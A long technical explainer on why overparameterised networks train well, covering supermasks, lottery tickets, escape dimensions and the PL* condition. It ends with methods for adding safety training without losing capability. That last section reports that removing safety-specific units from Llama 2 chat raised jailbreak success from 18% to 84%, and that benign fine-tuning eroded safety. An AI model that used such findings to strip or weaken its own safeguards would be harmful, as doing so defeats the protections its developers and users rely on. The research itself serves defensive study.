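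"Supermasks in Superposition" splits the thousand ImageNet classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each and finds a mask for each task in the same randomly initialised ResNet-50. The masks average 89.6% accuracy and take up 195 megabytes, compared with 92.6% and 10.2 gigabytes for 100 separately trained networks. The random weights need almost no storage because a computer can regenerate them from their random seed.

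In a larger test, each task used the MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. One random network learned 2,500 such tasks, each with its own mask. After 250 tasks it classified 94.9% of new images correctly, even though it first had to identify which task an image came from.

To identify the task, the method blends all the masks in equal parts and runs the image through the blended network. It then calculates which mask's share, if raised, would reduce the output's uncertainty fastest, and uses only that mask. This works because a mask tends to produce confident outputs only on the task it was made for. Wortsman and colleagues report that the method fails on harder and less uniform tasks, when networks are overconfident under the wrong mask.

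These experiments show that a fixed set of weights can contain many solutions, but each mask has to satisfy only one task. In the earlier example with five numbers, the subset 0.81, 0.18 and −0.62 sums to 0.37, and the remaining two numbers, 0.93 and −0.45, sum to 0.48. If one task needs a weight of 0.37 and another needs 0.48, each task can have its own mask, but no single mask can satisfy both because it gives the weight only one value. Keeping all five numbers gives 0.85, which is wrong for both tasks.

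Using a separate mask for each demand works when the network has a signal for which demand applies. Accuracy, robustness and fairness apply to the same inputs at the same time, so the network can't meet them one at a time by switching masks.

### Good settings around pretrained weights

A pretrained language model is far from random, and the settings close to its weights turn out to contain many useful variants. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how many by adding a small random number to every weight and testing the result. They define the solution density as

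δ(m) = P( s(θ + e) ≥ s(θ) + m ),

where θ stands for the pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, m is the required improvement, and e is random noise from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in these measurements. If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least five points higher than the original, the density for a gain of five points is 3%.

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The density rose steadily with model size for each of the several values of m tested. For some tasks, more than half of the noisy copies beat the original. Larsen and colleagues found that smaller random search spaces suffice when the search starts closer to the good settings. Pretraining seems to have a related effect, since random guessing achieved almost nothing from untrained weights or with a small model such as the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2.

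Pretraining on varied data also appears to matter. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then tested it on a straight line. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, its noisy copies produced varied continuations, some of which fitted the line better than the original's. When it had been trained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect, so noise could not improve it. When it was untrained, small amounts of noise hardly changed its predictions.

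The good copies are mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. If some copies were simply better models, they would rank highly on every task. Instead, the copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others. As a measure of this, Gan and Isola use

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks).

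D is 0 when all tasks rank the copies in the same order and 1 when the rankings are unrelated on average. It rose with model size, so a setting's quality on one task is a weaker predictor of its quality on another in larger models, even though these models have more good settings nearby for each task.

To use these specialists, Gan and Isola generate up to 5,000 noisy copies, keep the 50 that do best on a task, and have them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with the same amount of training compute. The comparison favours this method, because the 50 copies voted while the fine-tuned models usually gave a single answer. On an arithmetic puzzle where the fine-tuned models could also vote, their accuracy rose to about 79%, and the differences between methods shrank as training went on. A single noisy copy did much worse than the group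 of 50.

Gan and Isola also fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers from its 50 best copies. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, while a vote among the 50 copies reached 76.4%. One set of weights can therefore be nearly as accurate as the 50 copies voting together, but all 50 were chosen for the same task.

Gan and Isola caution that part of the improvement from random guessing is superficial, because a strict marking program counts a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format. For the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, better formatting raised the share of questions marked correct by 19.0 percentage points, and newly correct answers raised it by another 12.3. Formatting therefore accounted for about 60% of the gain. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting. A high solution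 density may partly mean that many small changes push a model towards the expected format.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search on 18 language models. They made 300 noisy copies of each, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions, and tested those 20 on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one selected copy still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did. When there are many candidates, some can score well by luck, so a second set of questions is needed to tell which ones are really better.

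They also ran the search on nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language, copying the input or applying a letter cipher, and found improved copies in only eight of the models. The search was smaller than Gan and Isola's largest ones, so it may have missed some good settings. Still, the results suggest that thickets depend heavily on the model and the task.

Gröger and colleagues found that adding a fixed set of numbers to each layer's activity, whatever the input, raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. This may explain why selection can work without training. If a task needs only a shift in roughly the right direction, random noise will sometimes produce it.

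To test this, they varied the size and direction of a learned push and recorded how far it could change before losing half its benefit. Noise never produced an improved copy in the quarter of cases with the narrowest range, but it did in 17% of cases in the widest quarter. This supports the explanation, although the correlation between the range's width and the density of good copies was moderate, at 0.43.

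### Training a random one per cent of the weights

Fine-tuning can also succeed when it changes only a few randomly chosen weights. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a language model produces answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. They trained a random 1% of the weights and froze the rest at their pretrained values. The frozen weights still take part in every calculation, so these "tickets" are not subnetworks in the sense used for pruning.

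The experiments used 20 random selections of weights for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and another 20 for one with 0.5 billion. The models were trained on mathematics problems or on sorting names alphabetically. The paper reports in one place that all 20 selections succeeded, and in another that nearly all of them matched or exceeded full fine-tuning. Any two selections shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance, so no particular group of weights was essential.

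Performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning down to about 0.05% of the weights but dropped sharply at 0.01%. Training also failed more often than in full fine-tuning and needed learning rates at least a hundred times higher. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models.

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the result to the small steps this kind of training takes. Each step changes the model's answers only slightly, and they argue that only a few directions in the space of weights have much effect on those answers. They estimate about 44 such directions for the smaller model on the sorting task. Almost any large random selection of weights can then produce nearly the same change as full fine-tuning.

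This account does not predict the point at which performance falls. For the smaller model, 0.01% of the weights is about 49,000, more than a thousand times the estimated number of directions. The proof requires more weights than directions, but it does not establish how many more are needed for a good approximation.

If the explanation is right, the 20 selections provide less choice than 20 substantially different solutions would. They would be close to a case of parameter redundancy, which gives little help in meeting further constraints on the model's answers.

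### From one solution per demand to one for all

A large number of solutions for each demand does not imply that any solution meets all of them. Suppose a model must meet five demands, and 10% of the candidates meet each one. If the demands are independent, the share that meets all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. For a single demand, 29 random candidates give a 95% chance of success. For all five together, it takes about 300,000.

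The argument from abundance can still explain why suitable masks exist despite this calculation. Each extra weight in a random network doubles the number of masks, and each demand divides the number of suitable masks by ten. Between three and four extra weights therefore make up for one demand, and 17 make up for all five. A network with millions of weights still has a vast number of suitable masks after the five demands reduce that number by a factor of 100,000. But finding one by blind search takes 100,000 times as many tries, on average, as it would without the demands.

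This reply depends on the demands being independent. If the same candidates meet all five demands, the joint share is 10%, and the extra demands rule out no further candidates. The joint share is zero if two of the demands never hold together, however many candidates there are. Real demands may overlap in some places and conflict in others, so the share of candidates that meet each demand does not determine the share that meet all of them.

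Gan and Isola's specialists, the copies that gain most on one task, tend to lose on others. When that happens, fewer candidates meet both demands than if success on each were independent. Gröger and colleagues found a milder sign of conflict. A learned push kept at least half its benefit when they turned its direction by up to 50 degrees. For traits such as a language or a persona, that limit fell to 26 degrees when they turned the push towards the one for another trait. This does not show that the traits are incompatible, because turning one push towards another is different from applying both.

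Voting does not remove the problem either, because it works only if each demand is already met by most of the voters. If five specialists each meet a different one of the five demands, then on every demand the other four outvote the one that gets it right.

A search can avoid the factor of 100,000 by meeting the demands one at a time. At a density of 10%, the first demand takes ten candidates on average. If the density is also 10% for each further demand near the setting just found, all five take about 50 candidates. This advantage disappears if meeting a new demand undoes the earlier ones. Gradient descent can do better still, because it follows the slope of the loss instead of guessing.

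## Why wide networks are easier to train

Following the slope of the loss is faster than guessing weights, but it can end at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though better settings exist elsewhere. Narrow networks often get stuck this way, but wide ones rarely do. For example, a network with four hidden units may fail to learn a task from most random starts even when four units are enough to solve it. Extra width therefore helps training find a solution, as well as helping ensure that one exists. The best-known explanation is the lottery ticket conjecture, but recent experiments provide evidence against its usual form.

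### The lottery account

Frankle and Carbin reasoned that extra parameters help training by supplying "more combinations of subnetworks that are potential winning tickets". Slides from a 2020 Princeton course give the advice "just buy a lot of tickets and some will likely win". Forum writers have described training similarly. Flint's *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes a network as a "huge number of sparse subnetworks", and training as a process that finds the trainable ones, strengthens them and weakens the others. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that a subnetwork already decent at the task is "reinforced and all other sub-networks are dampened", though he later expressed doubts. One blog compares training to placing the same bet "a thousand times in parallel".

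Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, collected 40 such statements from papers, blogs and slides. They chose the quotations by hand, so the collection shows that the account is in circulation but not how common it is. They find three premises in it:

- Sufficiency: a network trains successfully if it contains one good subnetwork at the start.
- Independence: each subnetwork succeeds or fails regardless of the rest of the network.
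- Scaling: the chance of success therefore grows with the number of subnetworks.

Few of the quoted writers state all three premises, which together imply that training a wide network is like training many small networks side by side and keeping the best one.

### Adding a unit to a winning ticket

The parts of a wide network are unlikely to train independently, because the gradient for each weight depends on the whole network's output. Suppose the output on the only training example is a + b, and the target is 1. If a starts at 0.2 and b is missing, the output is too low, so gradient descent raises a. If b is added and starts at 1.5, the output is 1.7, so gradient descent lowers a instead.

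Martinelli and colleagues tested whether containing a winning ticket is sufficient for a network to train successfully, using a task that four ReLU units can solve perfectly. They trained 100 four-unit networks from random starting weights, and seven reached essentially zero loss. They treated the starting weights of those seven as winning tickets, added a fifth unit with random weights to each, and trained all five units together, trying 30 different random units per ticket. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded, whereas all of them should have if a winning ticket were sufficient. The training used a high-precision method without random batches, so the failures came from the added unit, not from chance during training.

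The larger network succeeds only if the four original units reach a solution and the fifth stops interfering with it. The fifth unit can do this by contributing nothing or by sharing another unit's function, but the ticket doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

They also tested tickets from iterative magnitude pruning, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They restored a random half of the deleted connections, chose starting values for them that turned the ticket's first gradient as far as possible from the direction it would have had alone, and then trained the network normally. The enlarged networks ended up less accurate than the tickets alone at nearly every size. The restored connections helped only after the heaviest pruning, perhaps because those tickets were too small for the task.

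When the restored connections had ordinary random values, the networks did as well as the original tickets or slightly better. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a winning ticket always suffices, but the lottery account is about ordinary random networks. The search for opposing values could also make the restored weights larger, so some of the damage may come from generally poor starting values. The five-unit experiment is therefore better evidence that a winning ticket doesn't always suffice under normal conditions, although it used a much simpler task.

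These results do not conflict with the original pruning experiments or the search for strong lottery tickets. Iterative magnitude pruning deletes weights that end training close to zero, so it selects subnetworks for which the other weights turned out to matter little. In the search for strong tickets, a mask removes every weight outside the ticket, whereas ordinary training leaves those weights in place, where they can help or interfere.

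### Failure rates and the number of subnetworks

If subnetworks were independent, failure would become extremely rare after a small increase in width. A network with eight hidden units contains 70 sets of four. Suppose each set has a 50% chance of failing, and the whole network fails only if all 70 do. The probability of failure is then

0.5⁷⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²¹.

Martinelli and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with measured failure rates. They trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven units on another task that four units can solve. Wider networks failed less often, but the failure rate fell far more slowly than predicted from the number of subnetworks.

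This is partly because the subnetworks overlap. In a network of eight units, each unit belongs to 35 of the 70 four-unit sets, so one badly placed unit can affect half of them. Even sets with no units in common influence each other's gradients through the network's output.

Other definitions of a ticket give more modest predictions. One counts only groups that share no units, so a network of width eight has two tickets of four units each. Another treats each unit as a ticket, which succeeds if it learns a feature the task needs, and requires at least four successes. The table shows what each definition predicts for eight units if a four-unit network fails half the time.

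| What counts as an independent ticket | Predicted chance that all eight units together fail |
|---|---|
| Every set of four units | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Each unit, with at least four successes needed | about 1 in 270 |
| Two groups of four with no shared units | 1 in 4 |

In the experiment, the failure rate fell faster than predicted for separate groups and more slowly than predicted for independent units. Four widths are too few to establish the exact form of the curve, but the results rule out the enormous benefit that makes the lottery account sound convincing.

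### How an extra unit opens a way out

Martinelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the shape of the loss, which they call escape dimensions. It builds on a theorem Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 about what happens to a local minimum when we split one unit into two in a network with one hidden layer and one output.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the correct outputs are 2, 1 and 2. The network has one unit, which uses an exponential curve to keep the arithmetic short:

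f(x) = v · e^(wx).

When w is 0, the output is v for every input, and the best value of v is 5/3. The sum of the squared errors is then 0.67. Changing w raises the output at one end but lowers it at the other, and setting it to 0.5, for example, increases the total error to 1.98. No small change to v or w helps, so this is a local minimum. Splitting the unit changes the situation as follows:

1. Replace the unit with two copies that have input weights of 0 and output weights of 5/6. Together they still output 5/3 on every input.
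2. The gradient is still zero, because each copy receives the original unit's gradient or half of it, and all of those gradients were zero.
3. Move the input weights apart, to 0.5 and −0.5. One copy now raises the output on the right, and the other raises it on the left. The outputs become 1.88, 1.67 and 1.88, and the total error falls to 0.47.
4. Continue until the input weights are 1.317 and −1.317, and reduce both output weights to 0.5. The network now fits all three examples, apart from rounding.

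The local minimum has become a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Moving both copies the same way still increases the loss, but moving them in opposite directions, which the one-unit network cannot do, reduces it.

Identical copies of a unit stay identical during training, so gradient descent can't leave the saddle without some small difference between them. Martinelli and colleagues show this with a three-unit network that gets stuck while learning to match a four-unit target network. They split one unit into two at the start of training and made the copies' output weights differ very slightly. The copies moved together until the network approached the old minimum, then separated, and all four units reached the target's weights. The experiment also worked without the deliberate difference, probably because rounding errors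 introduced one.

Whether the split lets the network escape depends on how the copies share the output weight. In the example above, output weights of 10/3 and −5/3 also add up to 5/3. But with these weights, separating the copies lowers the outputs at both ends, and no small change reduces the error, so gradient descent can still get stuck there. The network could escape if the output weights first shifted towards an equal split, but gradient descent does not make this shift because it leaves the error unchanged.

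The example also depends on the unit's response being an exponential curve, which bends everywhere. A ReLU is straight except at the point where it switches on. If small changes move no training example across that point, two copies of a ReLU unit can do nothing on the training data that one could not. With a finite set of examples, splitting a ReLU unit may therefore leave a flat local minimum, and escaping it takes a change large enough to switch the unit on or off for some example. The demonstration with three and four units used a smoothed ReLU.

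Later work extended the theorem to networks with more layers. But a saddle may be so flat that gradient descent takes a very long time to leave it. Leaving it may also lead only to a better local minimum, as it did when Martinelli and colleagues expanded a four-unit network to five units. Ordinary training also doesn't start from a narrow network with split units. The theorem shows that many settings that trap a narrow network do not trap a wider one, but a wider network could have other local minima.

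Simsek and colleagues counted the saddles that a network inherits from narrower ones. Some of these saddles form continuous families, as do the exact solutions when there are spare units. For a task that needs four units, their formulas give 51 families of inherited saddles and 24 families of solutions at width four. At width five the counts are 181 and 360, and at width eight they are 6,051 and 287,784, or nearly 50 families of solutions for each family of inherited saddles.

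The count has a similar weakness to the count of lottery tickets, because it does not measure how likely training is to reach each family. Training might reach a small family from many starting points. The count also omits any local minima that do not come from narrower networks. Experiments still support the general trend it predicts. When networks were trained to imitate a 30-unit classifier of handwritten digits, a larger share reached a low loss as width increased, and the loss of the less successful ones also fell.

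### Training as solving equations

Liu and colleagues guarantee more directly that gradient descent will succeed. Many older proofs require the loss to be convex, meaning that as the weights move in a straight line from one setting to another, the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. In the earlier model with two weights a and b and loss (1 − ab)², the average of two exact solutions may not be an exact solution. A curved set of exact solutions therefore rules out convexity, even close to a solution.

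Another approach is to ask whether training can correct all the errors at once. Each output's gradient lists how quickly that output changes with each weight. If two outputs have similar gradients, a weight change that raises one also raises the other. The tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between these gradients, measures how strongly the outputs are linked in this way.

Suppose two constraints have gradients of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The tangent kernel has 1 on the diagonal and c off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. Training removes errors that the two outputs share at rate 1 + c. It removes opposite errors, where one output is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, at rate 1 − c.

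If c is 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01. Correcting the output that is too high lowers both outputs, and correcting the other raises both by almost as much, so the two corrections nearly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.5 and half the sum of squared errors as the loss, each step multiplies the opposite errors by

1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995.

Reducing the errors by a factor of 100 takes 919 steps. If c is 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.9 and each step multiplies the errors by 0.55, so eight steps are enough. Both calculations assume that the gradients stay the same during training.

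For any number of constraints, Liu and colleagues express the requirement as

‖∇L‖² ≥ μL,

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and μ is a positive number. They call this the PL* condition, after the mathematicians Polyak and Łojasiewicz. For squared errors, μ can be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Wherever the condition holds, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero too, so there are no bad local minima. With small enough steps, the loss also shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, which is known as geometric or exponential convergence.

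The condition must hold throughout a region around the starting point with a radius on the order of 1/μ. Because the steps shrink along with the loss, their total length is limited, so gradient descent reaches a solution without leaving the region. The theorem therefore proves both that a solution exists and that gradient descent reaches it. It applies to the whole network and doesn't require any subnetwork to succeed alone.

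The condition fails where the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is zero. In the two-weight model, the kernel is the single number a² + b², which is zero only at (0, 0). The gradient is zero there, but the loss is 1. According to *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), with M parameters and n equations, the set of points where the condition fails should generally have M − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the space of weights. For the network with 10 million parameters and 500,000 equations, the difference is 9,500,001 dimensions. This suggests that these points become rarer as the surplus of parameters grows, but it doesn't show that every starting point is far from them.

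Extra parameters make random directions nearly perpendicular, but they don't necessarily do the same for gradients. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.01, and in a space of a million weights about 0.001. If gradients behaved the same way, the smallest eigenvalue would be close to 1 when there are far more weights than constraints.

Real gradients are not random, because related inputs activate many of the same units. In a network that has random ReLU units and trains only its output weights, the gradient of the output for a given input is the list of unit activities. None of these is negative, so even perpendicular inputs have overlapping gradients. As the network gets wider, the cosine between those gradients approaches about 0.32 instead of zero. For two inputs with a cosine of 0.99, the cosine between the gradients also approaches 0.99.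 Adding more random units therefore doesn't help this network quickly learn to give nearly identical photographs different labels.

Width also helps because each weight in a very wide network has to move only slightly, so the kernel hardly changes during training. Liu and colleagues show that, near the starting point, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue changes by at most on the order of one over the square root of the width. If the eigenvalue starts at 0.01 and can change by up to 0.02, it could fall to zero. In a network 100 times as wide, it can change by at most 0.002, so it stays at least 0.008 and training continues to make progress. The proof still needs the eigenvalue to start safely above zero, which depends on the training inputs as well as the network.

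Some networks, including many large language models, cannot fit their training data exactly. For these, Liu and colleagues propose requiring the condition only while the loss is above some threshold. They prove that if the condition holds throughout that part of training, the loss approximately reaches the threshold.

A nearly constant kernel also means that the network behaves like a linear model during training. It adjusts how much it uses the features that its random initial weights provide, but each unit continues to respond to much the same inputs. Many real networks, however, learn new features. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that this can happen very early in training. In the networks it analyses, the pattern of active ReLU units already has little correlation with the initial pattern when accuracy is still around 50%.

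The PL* condition requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stay above zero, not that the kernel stay constant. But the proof for wide networks no longer guarantees this once the features change. New features could make the gradients for two similar photographs more different, which would speed up training, or more alike, which would slow it down. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks whose features change little during training.

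### A race between units

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) keeps the idea that some parts of a network have a lucky start but applies it to single units. Her theory covers one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. When the starting weights are very small, each unit first turns towards a direction useful for the task, and similar units turn towards the same direction. While a unit points far from its target direction, its weights hardly grow.

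Once the unit is close, growth speeds up. Let a be the length of the unit's input weights multiplied by the length of its output weights. Just before the loss falls, Pinson finds that a grows at the rate

λ · g · cos(δ) · a,

where λ is the learning rate, g is the strength of the error signal that reaches the unit, and δ is the remaining angle to the target direction. Suppose λg is 1 and two units have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6. If they start at the same size, the better-placed unit is about 20 times as large after 10 units of time. It then removes much of the error, which weakens the signal for every unit in its group, and the others stop growing before they catch up. Pruning can remove many of these small units afterwards.

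This account contradicts the independence premise, since the winning units hold back the rest, but it still explains why width could help. If the inputs have two dimensions, a random direction has a 1 in 18 chance of lying within 10 degrees of a given target. The chance that at least one unit starts that close is 44% with ten units and 94% with 50. These chances depend on the number of units, not on the far larger number of possible subnetworks. The failure rates that Martinelli and colleagues measured were much closer to the predictions from counting independent units than to those from counting subnetworks.

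Pinson tested the theory on CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden units and was trained on 200 images. With very small starting weights, a unit's initial angle to its target predicted its final size well. After training, merging units that pointed in almost the same direction left 150 and increased the loss by only 0.1%.

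The pattern was weaker under more usual conditions. With starting weights of a conventional size, the units lined up less, and merging them affected the loss. The exponential growth was also less clear, although the angle early in training still largely predicted which units would end up large. With 2,000 pictures, the growth pattern was weaker again. Pinson calls this network underparameterised, but it has more than 256,000 weights, or over 100 for each picture, so the weaker pattern cannot come from having fewer parameters than equations.

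*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the input weights and biases of a trained ReLU network align along a limited number of directions. This limit depends on the training inputs, not the width. Units that share a direction act as one, so a wide network can end training with the effective width of a much narrower one. The result concerns only the outcome of training, so it does not show that a race produced the alignment.

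Martinelli and colleagues reply that the race depends on special conditions. Pinson's equations assume that the starting weights are very small and that the same examples activate a unit throughout the period studied. She argues that units settle into a fixed activation pattern shortly before the loss falls, but accepts that the pattern can change afterwards. Units that started badly can then be close to a new target and catch up. Her tickets are also single units, whereas the original conjecture was about subnetworks with many connected parts.

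### Redefining the ticket

John Wentworth, another forum writer, proposed a larger revision, which Flint discusses. His tickets are the functions that a linear approximation of the starting network can produce. If θ₀ is the starting weights and Δθ is a change to them, each ticket has the form

F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x, θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Every choice of Δθ gives one ticket, and training selects one that fits the data. Together, these functions make up what Wentworth calls the parameter tangent space.

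If the model with output ab starts with a = 1 and b = 0.5, its output is 0.5, and the linear approximation is 0.5 + 0.5Δa + Δb. The smallest change that brings the approximation to 1 is to add 0.2 to a and 0.4 to b. The true output is then 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which is close to 1. In very wide networks, the weights move so little that the approximation can become almost exact.

Wentworth's version is therefore close to Liu and colleagues' account of wide networks with a nearly constant kernel. He still holds that training selects from a set that exists at the start, rather than building a solution step by step. Flint objected that he could not see how to divide the tangent space into tickets, and Wentworth answered that subnetworks no longer mattered. The tickets now form a continuous range, so there are no separate attempts to count. The revision shares a limitation with the constant-kernel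 theory, because a network that learns new features can reach functions that were not among the original tickets.

The independence premise does hold in some special cases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Each unit starts as a mixture of waves with different frequencies and ends with a single dominant frequency. The frequencies grow almost independently within a unit, at rates that depend on their own strength and timing, so the starting weights determine which one dominates. This lottery explains which frequency a unit learns, but it doesn't tell us whether a wider network is more likely to learn the task at all.

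Martinelli and colleagues accept that a different definition of a ticket might work. They say their counterexamples show only that the lottery premises do not always hold. They add that the premises may hold where units can be treated separately, such as in shallow networks with perpendicular inputs. A successful definition would have to specify what counts as a ticket, when one ticket is enough, and how the chance of success grows with the number of tickets. It would also have to predict the failure rates in their experiment, which none of their simple counts matched.

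## Adding a constraint without losing earlier ones

Developers often add demands to a network that has already learned something else. For example, a company may train a language model on general text and later teach it to refuse dangerous requests. If the later training uses only the new examples, nothing in the loss penalises damage to the old behaviour. Researchers call this damage interference. The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through safety or behavioural training.

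### Changes that the old behaviour ignores

The three-weight linear model from the first section shows how to avoid interference. With weights (1, 2, 0), it gives the correct outputs of 1 and 2 on the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose we also want an output of 3 on (0, 0, 1), where the model outputs 0. The smallest change that works is to raise the third weight by 3. But both old inputs also use that weight, so their outputs rise to 4 and 5.

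A change of (a, b, c) to the weights preserves the old outputs only if a + c = 0 and b + c = 0, so it must be a multiple of (−1, −1, 1). Adding three times this vector to the weights gives (−2, −1, 3), which met the same requirement in the discussion of pruning. This safe change has a length of about 5.2, compared with 3 for the harmful one. It has to be longer because two thirds of the squared length of (0, 0, 1) lies in directions that the old examples use, leaving only a third free.

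If the new demand concerns the input (1, −1, 0) instead, nothing is free, because the two old outputs already fix the output there.

In a network with hidden layers, the gradients of the losses play the part that the inputs play here. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, describe the effect of one training step on a new task with the equation

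change in L₁ = −η ⟨∇L₁, ∇L₂⟩,

where L₁ is the old task's loss, L₂ is the new task's loss and η is the learning rate. The brackets stand for the inner product, and ∇L₁ is the gradient at some point along the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step improves the old task as well. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the old task worse, and if they are perpendicular, it has no effect. A network that already fits the old examples exactly has nothing to gain, so any change to its outputs on them is harmful.

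### Projecting the new gradient

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to language models. Each weight matrix W in the model multiplies lists of activities. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the lists that reach W when the model processes general text. A change Δ to the weights leaves W's outputs on that text the same if ΔK = 0, because then

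(W + Δ)K = WK.

The method finds such changes as follows:

1. Run the original model on general text and record K for each weight matrix.
2. Calculate KKᵀ. It is much smaller than K, which has a column for every token, but a change that gives zero with one also gives zero with the other.
3. Find the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the general text uses the corresponding direction.
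4. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 0.0005, and make the others the columns of a matrix U.
5. During safety training, multiply each gradient by UUᵀ before using it to change the weights.

In the three-weight model, the columns of K are the two old inputs, and the eigenvalues of KKᵀ are 3, 1 and 0. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 points along (−1, −1, 1). Multiplying the harmful direction (0, 0, 1) by UUᵀ gives (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3), which points in the same direction as the safe change.

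The protection is only approximate in a real model, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and the threshold lets through some directions that the text uses slightly. It also depends on the sample, which in the main experiments was 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never increases the safety loss. But the loss may not fall, because the projection can remove the whole gradient, as it would for the demand on (1, −1, 0).

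They tested the method on two open models, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The safety training used reinforcement learning, with a separate classifier to score the answers. The table gives some of the results in per cent. Lower is better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which count harmful answers, and higher is better on the rest.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
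|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |

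No mathematics or programming score fell by more than 0.7 percentage points, though the largest fall, Llama's on OlympiadBench, was about an eighth of a very low score. The largest loss on any capability test was Llama's 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. None of the tests was designed to measure needless refusals of harmless requests, so the overall loss in performance could be greater.

An earlier method called W-DOOR made Qwen about as safe as projection did on HarmBench and slightly safer on SORRY-Bench, but it reduced Qwen's mathematical ability much more. Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 81.65% to 57.85% and its MATH score from 74.80% to 37.15%. Most of that loss therefore came from the training method, not from a conflict between safety and mathematics. BFPO, which trains on examples of helpfulness as well as safety, preserved capabilities about as well as projection, but its models were less safe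 in 13 of 14 comparisons.

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model's answer probabilities. When Niu and colleagues trained without the penalty or the projection, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. Adding the penalty prevented most of that loss but made the models much less safe, probably because it discourages every change in the answers, including the intended ones. The projection blocks only changes along directions that the model uses for the general text.

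Protecting more of a model's existing behaviour leaves less room for a new constraint. As Niu and colleagues increased the sample of general text from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe. A larger sample protects more directions, so fewer remain for safety training. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold also protects more directions and had the same effect.

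### Training the spare units

One can also look for unused units rather than unused directions. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, score each unit of a language model by how much its activity varies on a set of text, multiplied by the squared size of its output weights. They compute one score on text that tests safety and another on text that tests general ability. Units that score low on both are redundant, and removing them should do little harm.

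One study of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 classed about 15% of the units as redundant, 1.3% as mattering only for safety, and around 70% as mattering for both safety and general ability. Removing the safety-only units raised the success rate of attacks without a protective system prompt from 18% to 84%, but lowered average accuracy on general tasks by only 1.3 points.

Li and Kim also compared the chat model with the model before its safety training. About four fifths of the units that were redundant before this training were still redundant afterwards. Most of the units that became important for safety had already been important for general ability. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to make particular use of spare units, even when the network has plenty of them.

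Retraining a safe model can also make it less safe. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the share of answers rated highly harmful on one test rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. It rose to only 7.2% when Li and Kim froze the safety units and the most important 6% of the shared units, and to 4.5% when they froze all the safety and shared units. Some safety was still lost, possibly because the frozen units receive signals from other units that continue to change.

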